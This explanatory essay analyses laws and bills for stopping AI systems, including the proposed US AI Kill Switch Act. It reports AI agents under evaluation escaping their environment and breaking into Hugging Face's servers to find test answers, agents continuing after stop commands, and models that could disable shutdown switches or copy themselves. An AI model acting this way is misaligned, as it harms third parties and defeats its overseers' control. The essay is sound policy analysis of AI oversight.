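The US government got two AI models stopped in June 2026, using a law made for another purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to selected organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. This led Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone.

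The government said it acted because somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

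The directive stopped both models very quickly, which shows that the government has some power to stop an AI system without a special AI law. But an export control restricts who can use a technology, not whether it runs. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, both models would have remained available to Americans, including any who knew how to get around the safeguards. The same directive would not have stopped a dangerous agent with a domestic operator and domestic users.

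Export law also provided no public test for when to stop a model or when to restart it. The government didn't publish the directive or state its legal basis, according to *The Law of Stop*. An executive order issued a week earlier had created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, and stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval before release. Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for restoring access while customers waited.

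### Trading, driving and weapons

Some industries have had stopping rules for years. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel only one algorithm's orders if needed.

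The stop applies only to unexecuted orders. It doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through, just as stopping the records agent doesn't unsend its emails. A companion regulation gives exchanges their own kill function, which they can use if a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. The firm and the exchange therefore each have a stop, and the exchange's works even if the firm has lost control of its computers.

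German road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely while it is operating and must do so without delay if the vehicle signals that deactivation is necessary. The vehicle must also be able to reach a "risk-minimal state", which the law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This definition is specific enough for an inspector to check compliance.

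Driving regulators can also order stops. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. However, a recall does not always require a stop. When the US safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and the remedy was a software update.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The weapon has to stop by default when it leaves its limits, so the rule still works if a stop order can't reach it. But the directive is department policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it.

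The laws and rules divide as follows:

| Law or rule | Duty to build a stop | Duty to use it | Authority's power to order one | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withdrawal or recall | Duties from December 2027 or August 2028, powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Only under the voluntary Code | Yes | Power since August 2026 |
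| South Korea, informatization act | Recommended only | When an agency requests it | Yes | Since 2020 |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | No | No | Only to end a violation | Since January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | No | For illegal content | Yes, for the service | Since August 2023 |
| China, human-like services | No | For major security threats | Yes, for the service | Since July 2026 |
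| Vietnam, AI law | No | After a serious incident | Yes | Since March 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | No, unless the developer's framework promises it | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | From January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | By revoking a licence | A court can order a licensee to stop | Since August 2026 |
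| US export controls | No | No | Yes, over foreign access | Used in June 2026 |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Not in the kill-function rule | Exchanges can cancel orders after an authority suspends a firm | Since 2018 |
| German driverless vehicle rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, through permits | Since 2021 |
| Pentagon weapons directive | Yes | Yes | The military commands its own systems | Since 2023 |

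### Where existing law falls short

Perez argues that these rules together don't form a workable law for stopping AI agents. Most are written as if a system could be stopped in one place, rather than at several levels with different owners. None of the forty texts in the survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. No law requires the companies involved to coordinate a stop, or to confirm that the agent has stopped running.

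The duty to stop an AI system can also fall on a company that lacks the means to stop it. Under the AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company, which may still be running the model, must give the new provider information and technical access, but these obligations are mainly for proving compliance with the Act, not for stopping the system.

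Older laws cover what happens during and after a stop in much more detail. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. AI laws have no comparable procedure for returning a system to service, so the June withdrawal ended in negotiation.

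Disasters have sometimes led regulators to set rules for the condition a system is left in after it stops. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, which cut off the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Canada then ordered railways to take specific steps to secure unattended trains. AI law still mostly regulates the decision to stop a system rather than the condition it is left in.

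Perez's count of seven laws out of forty probably understates how much law there is, because the survey leaves out laws about existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. An AI agent that trades shares in Europe already comes under the kill-function rule, whether a language model or a simple formula chooses the trades. The count better describes the law for agents outside such industries, including the one moving customer records.

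### Is the missing piece legal or technical?

Perez also used about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database to examine whether law is what's missing in practice. Two AI models from rival companies coded each report separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using preset rules and personal review. Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop. Built-in technical mechanisms accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops, and the rest came from companies' own decisions, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

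In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been possible but that something necessary was missing. The missing element was a legal power or duty in 506 of these incidents (80%) and technology in the other 126. This is the main evidence for the argument that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem.

The result depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a takedown duty and a remedy that works across borders. But one could also call these gaps technical, because reliably screening such content before it spreads isn't feasible. Both AI coders cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Reclassifying all of them would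 go too far, though, since a takedown duty would clearly help some victims.

For agents, the result is the opposite, even under Perez's own coding. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases, which mostly involved vehicles and robots. The numbers are small, and the coders agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. Perez acknowledges this difference and concludes that agents call for a duty to maintain the ability to stop them, as well as clearer powers to order a stop.

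Of the seven binding AI laws, only the EU's requires companies to build in a way to stop the system. That requirement covers only high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Another power to order a stop would have done little in most of those 30 cases, because there was no mechanism to carry out the order.

The database is biased because a stop that works before anyone is hurt may never be listed as a public incident, so 80% is not an estimate of how often attempts to stop AI fail.

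### What an injunction can do

If no AI law applies, someone harmed by an agent can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. Courts accounted for 41 of the 241 stops in Perez's study, and 28 of those stops were on public-law grounds such as constitutional or human rights. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

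An injunction can be narrow. Colgan and colleagues, for example, preferred a court order limited to one agent's servers over a power cut. The claimant may not need to know who is responsible. An English court has issued an injunction against "persons unknown" to stop the spread of intimate images, and American courts have authorised investigators to disrupt networks of hijacked computers. Similar orders might work against an agent whose operator nobody can identify, if investigators can find the infrastructure it uses.

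The main limitation of court orders is that they take time. Someone has to notice the harm, gather evidence and bring a case, and in US federal courts a claimant seeking an urgent order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The employee who spots wrong addresses at 11.55 p.m. can't get a court order before the invoices go out at midnight. Perez concludes that courts deal best with large, visible harms. They do badly with small harms spread across many victims, and worst with catastrophes that develop faster than a judge can act.

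An injunction also binds people and companies rather than software, so it depends on someone willing and able to carry it out. In *Epic v. Apple*, a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment options. Apple allowed the links but charged commission on the purchases and showed customers a warning screen designed to discourage them. The court found Apple in contempt. A developer ordered to "suspend" an agent could likewise comply while leaving most of its activity running, unless the order specifies which processes, credentials and connections must end.

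Checking compliance is harder still when the order concerns a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on pictures it had used without proper consent. The proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. Weights are easy to copy, and an outsider can't readily confirm that no copy remains. A court enforcing an injunction would face the same problem.

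Courts can block stops as well as order them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, criticising the government for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second suspension with much the same effect, and an appeal court held that this didn't violate the judge's injunction, which covered only the first. An order to stop all AI agents of a certain type could meet the same objection if only one had caused harm. To defend the order, the authority would need evidence about the other agents, and the companies it was trying to stop would hold most of that evidence.

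## Proposed kill-switch laws and the objections to them

Most of the kill-switch proposals of 2026 followed one incident in July, and one company held most of the evidence about it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

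Nobody told the agents to do this, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe any of them refusing a stop order. They kept working on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks the agents mentioned in messages to one another, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

### Ten days to stop one family of models

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on its own servers and had already begun to contain the damage when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI took longer to stop the models. After an alert on 19 July, staff ended the test runs under way, and on 20 July they blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July they reported having shut down all work on the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff shut down a saved version they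 had missed. Stopping every copy took ten days from the 19 July alert, even though the model had no outside customers and ran on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. In August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system, as improved since the break-in, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In July, its earlier monitors covered much of the company's other work but not these tests. OpenAI could have ended the run in June, but it didn't see the problem clearly or decide to act.

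### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to make rules about stop mechanisms and to order their use.

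The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company comes under it if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days, CISA would have to update these definitions and require each company to be able to:

1. stop inference
2. end users' access
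3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
4. shut the system down

Only the third necessarily leaves other customers unaffected. In the records case, the AI company could use it to cut off only the agent that is scrambling addresses.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, says that the bill would establish a graduated response, but the bill's text only directs the Secretary to consider requiring one. The possible steps are slowing the system or limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill doesn't require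 a system to halt in a safe state, so whether a stop leaves customers with partly moved records would depend on rules not yet written.

The power to order a stop begins with a "covered incident", which is any of the following if it happens outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
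- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by subverting a monitor or obtaining its own weights

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four kinds of stop, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must check this through an audit, an inspection or other evidence, and report to Congress.

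The duties to preserve data and to confirm the stop would fill two of the gaps that Perez found in existing law. OpenAI's experience shows why confirming the stop matters, because staff found the last version of the research model six days after they had reported the whole family shut down.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether the court may suspend the order while it hears the case, although federal appeals courts can generally suspend agency orders. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for letting the company restart, so a company, unlike the owners of a grounded 737 MAX, might not know what it had to fix.

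Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, in both cases after a hearing. These fines would deter large companies less than small ones. The larger fine would soon ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which would probably be more effective against a very large company.

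The bill hasn't become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, the bill lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Its prospects may then improve, because Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and expects his party to control the chamber. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu also plans a broader bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

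### Would the July breach have counted?

The sponsors present the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach, and in their announcement they name GPT-5.6 Sol as the model responsible. OpenAI later attributed the breach mostly to the unreleased research model, so the bill fits the breach less well.

Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude the research model. The text also allows a broader reading. Offering a system to third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, but the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. The duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so once OpenAI's commercial models bring the company under the law, its unreleased models might be covered too. CISA could settle this in its rules, and should, because a company's most capable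 model is often unreleased.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI was running an evaluation, and the agents were still looking for its answers when they entered Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing it excludes, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the environment once the agents had left it. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so either side might win.

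The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that treated every instance as an emergency would discourage such testing. Congress could keep that protection and still cover incidents like the one in July by ending the exclusion whenever a test affects a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the intrusion there ended before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. The duty to report might have helped more. The agents that reached the internet in May were in training runs, and training isn't obviously a form of structured testing. If their behaviour counted as loss of control and the bill covered unreleased models, OpenAI would have owed the government a report around 10 June, about 15 days after its internal team noticed and a month before the break-in.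 Officials might still have missed the danger, as OpenAI's own staff did.

The sponsors' second example is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, after someone showed a way around the models' safeguards. The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the order to withdraw them either, because none of its four kinds of incident covers a weakness that hasn't yet led to an incident.

### Other cases at the edge of the text

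| Case | Could the Secretary order a stop? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The records agent scrambles addresses | No | It is an error that does far less than $100 million of damage |
| The records agent ignores an order to stop | Perhaps | Ignoring an order may not be "interference", and one agent may not be the "technology" |
| A safety test finds that a model hides its abilities from a monitor | No | The discovery happened in structured testing |
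| Experts warn that a released model could cause a disaster next week | No | No incident has occurred |
| A new company's first model escapes its control | Probably not | The company had no revenue in the previous year |
| Someone misuses a downloaded copy of a published model | Perhaps, but to little effect | The developer can't stop a copy on someone else's computer |

The revenue test could also leave out a new model from a large company. The company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year. If the phrase means one particular model, the law wouldn't cover a model released in June 2026 until 2027 at the earliest, because that model earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of the company's large models together, revenue from the older ones would count. The broader reading makes more sense of the bill, but developers replace their models so often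 that Congress ought to specify it.

The computing test has a similar weakness. If a company trains a model with computing worth $150 million and cloud prices then fall by 40%, the same computing is worth $90 million. The bill sets no date for the "prevailing" price, so the law might stop covering a dangerous model when prices fall.

### California's first attempt and what came after

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed a bill with a more precise shutdown clause. SB 1047 (2024) required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that exceeded a set amount of computation, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began. This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and any modified versions, but only if the developer controlled them. The developer had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and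 take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 handled several of the hard cases better than the federal bill does. Its duties began before training, so they would have applied to a model like OpenAI's research model even if nobody else could use it. It calculated the cost of computing using prices at the start of training. It also didn't require developers to stop copies beyond their control, which addressed an early complaint from people who publish weights. However, it gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown, so the decision would have stayed with the developer unless the state went to court.

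Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also relies on the cost of computing. Supporters can reply that the models behind the July breach were large, and that the Secretary may revise the definition each year. This reply will be less convincing to anyone who, like OpenAI, expects cheap models to reach the same abilities soon.

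By September 2026 Newsom himself wanted a kill switch. His executive order of 18 September enlisted an expert panel and told state officials to advance a kill switch. Such an order generally can't create new duties for companies, because that requires a statute. On 18 November the state published recommendations calling for baseline safety standards set by California. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, counts them among three proposals from that month that rely on someone being able to recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. None of the three was law when the commentary appeared.

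On 24 September Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues list it with Lieu's bill, the California order and a Senate bill, S. 5417, as recent proposals to require AI kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals they discuss would let officials order a kill switch to be used. A law that only required installation would leave the decision to use it with the company, as SB 1047 did. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June.

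Another federal bill could limit what California does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state would learn through those duties when a stop was necessary. Trahan has since outlined a version that keeps state laws where they protect people more, but Broadband Breakfast had found no text for it by late November. Lieu would also let states go further than the federal rules.

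The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. A practical argument for its position is that many of the largest developers are American, so a British order could cut off British users without stopping a model that runs in Texas. But a British order would work on agents that run in British data centres. Refusing the power also doesn't protect the country from other governments' shutdown orders, as the June directive from Washington showed.

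### The case for letting officials decide

Supporters of kill-switch laws have a good argument about incentives, because a company that stops its own model harms its own business. OpenAI's decision on 27 June shows that a company can fail to stop a run even without bad faith. The on-call staff had an alert and could have ended the run, but judged that they didn't need to. They might have decided differently if the law had required them to report what they saw.

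The second argument is that a law would make authority clear. Lieu wants "clear authority and process" instead of unpublished directives like the one in June, and his bill does at least name the official, list the grounds and provide for a judge. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, adds that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down. That is nearly right for the United States, where no AI law requires that ability.

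The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for the rest of the bill, because a person can want every powerful AI system to have an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to have the power to use it.

The argument from speed is less convincing. In July, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to wide control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, while a company would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary could act sooner, on a victim's complaint or a news story, but three departments would still have to confer about a system that only its developer fully understands. A government order suits an incident that lasts for weeks, like the long run of warnings before July, but the company or software has to stop anything faster.

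### When is a stop justified?

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would activate it and lists the incidents that would justify doing so, but those incidents differ greatly in seriousness. Unintended conduct counts only if it kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, while interference with a shutdown counts even if it harms nobody.

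That could produce a very large number of reports. Suppose operators give a large company's agents a million stop commands a year, and the agents carry on after 0.3% of them, the highest rate that Biyani and colleagues found for the two most reliable models. If carrying on counts as interference, the company would have 3,000 covered incidents a year, most of them as minor as an agent finishing a spreadsheet after being told to stop. Officials might learn to ignore the reports, but each incident would still give them legal grounds to issue an order.

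A defender can point out that the order must be proportionate, so a trivial incident can't justify a shutdown. The low bar also lets the Secretary act on a warning sign before anybody dies. But an emergency order still requires that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part about graduated measures, which the Secretary has to consider when writing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another supporter, therefore inaccurately describes the bill as empowering the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

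This trigger doesn't account for the likelihood or size of the harm. Suppose a one-day stop would cost a model's customers $50 million, and a disaster would cost $2 billion. The stop is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. Strong laboratory evidence could easily establish a higher chance, yet the Secretary would have no power to act until the model did something on the list. A minor act of interference, however, could lead to an order even if it had almost no chance of causing a disaster. A trigger based on the chance and size of the harm would be closer to what supporters say they want, though it would be harder to prove to a judge that it had been met.

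### "On a whim"

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) raises the fear of political misuse, warning in its full headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI technology on a whim. This is overstated, because the Secretary would need a determination that an incident had occurred, would have to tell Congress, and could lose in court.

These protections are limited, though. The two officials the Secretary must consult also serve the president, and neither has to agree. The bill sets no standard of evidence. It exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws, which protects security details but also makes it harder for journalists to check the government's account. An order has no expiry date, so a government could keep a company closed for as long as the case took.

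The power to suspend particular users has received too little attention. Companies would have to be able to cut off anyone the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after an incident, and only in proportion to it. But with 3,000 minor incidents a year to choose from, a hostile official could probably find one that involved a campaign group's account.

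Supporters can fairly reply that officials already have a less accountable way to stop a model, as they showed in June. But the bill would leave that route open, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls. If the aim is to replace improvised stops with lawful ones, Congress would need to require emergency stops to use the new procedure. It could also limit a first order to a few days unless a court extended it, which would let officials act quickly on thin evidence but require better evidence for a longer stop.

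### Customers who depend on the model

A shutdown also stops the work of customers who did nothing wrong, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about business continuity. If the order came at 11.55 p.m., the company with the half-moved records would be worse off than if its own employee had pressed the button, because nobody there would have had a chance to close the firewall.

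The bill partly addresses this. It mentions backups and earlier versions of a model, and an earlier version is often a realistic substitute. It also requires a warning to users, but only after the Secretary has issued the order and only as far as practicable, so the service may already have stopped when the warning arrives. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with suppliers before any law requires them. That is sound advice. Officials can also order a stop more easily when customers have tested fallbacks, since fewer people would suffer.

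### An order needs something to carry it out

The last objection is that the debate has focused much more on who may order a shutdown than on whether anyone could carry it out. Semafor points out that advanced models can act against a switch, for example by disabling it or copying themselves elsewhere. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, which gives officials grounds to act, but it doesn't require companies to put the shutdown mechanism where a model can't reach it.

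The bill also doesn't require a company to test the mechanism. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary. CISA's annual rules could perhaps require drills, and without them the first real test might be an emergency. If a technical defect causes a violation, the bill doesn't count it as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could cover a shutdown mechanism that didn't work when the Secretary ordered its use. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in a similar way in September. The 30-day period makes sense for a late report or a faulty log, but Congress could easily exclude failed shutdowns from it.

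The order would also apply only to the covered company. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that an agent which has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader stops and more coordination. In July the agents used other organisations' accounts and servers, and Hugging Face had to end the intrusion on its own machines. The bill gives the Secretary no emergency power over a hosting company, cloud provider or data centre that isn't itself a covered company, and Colgan and colleagues found that officials couldn't quickly cut the power instead. A developer could therefore comply fully with an order, and prove it to an inspector, while a stolen copy of its model kept running in a data centre the order didn't cover.
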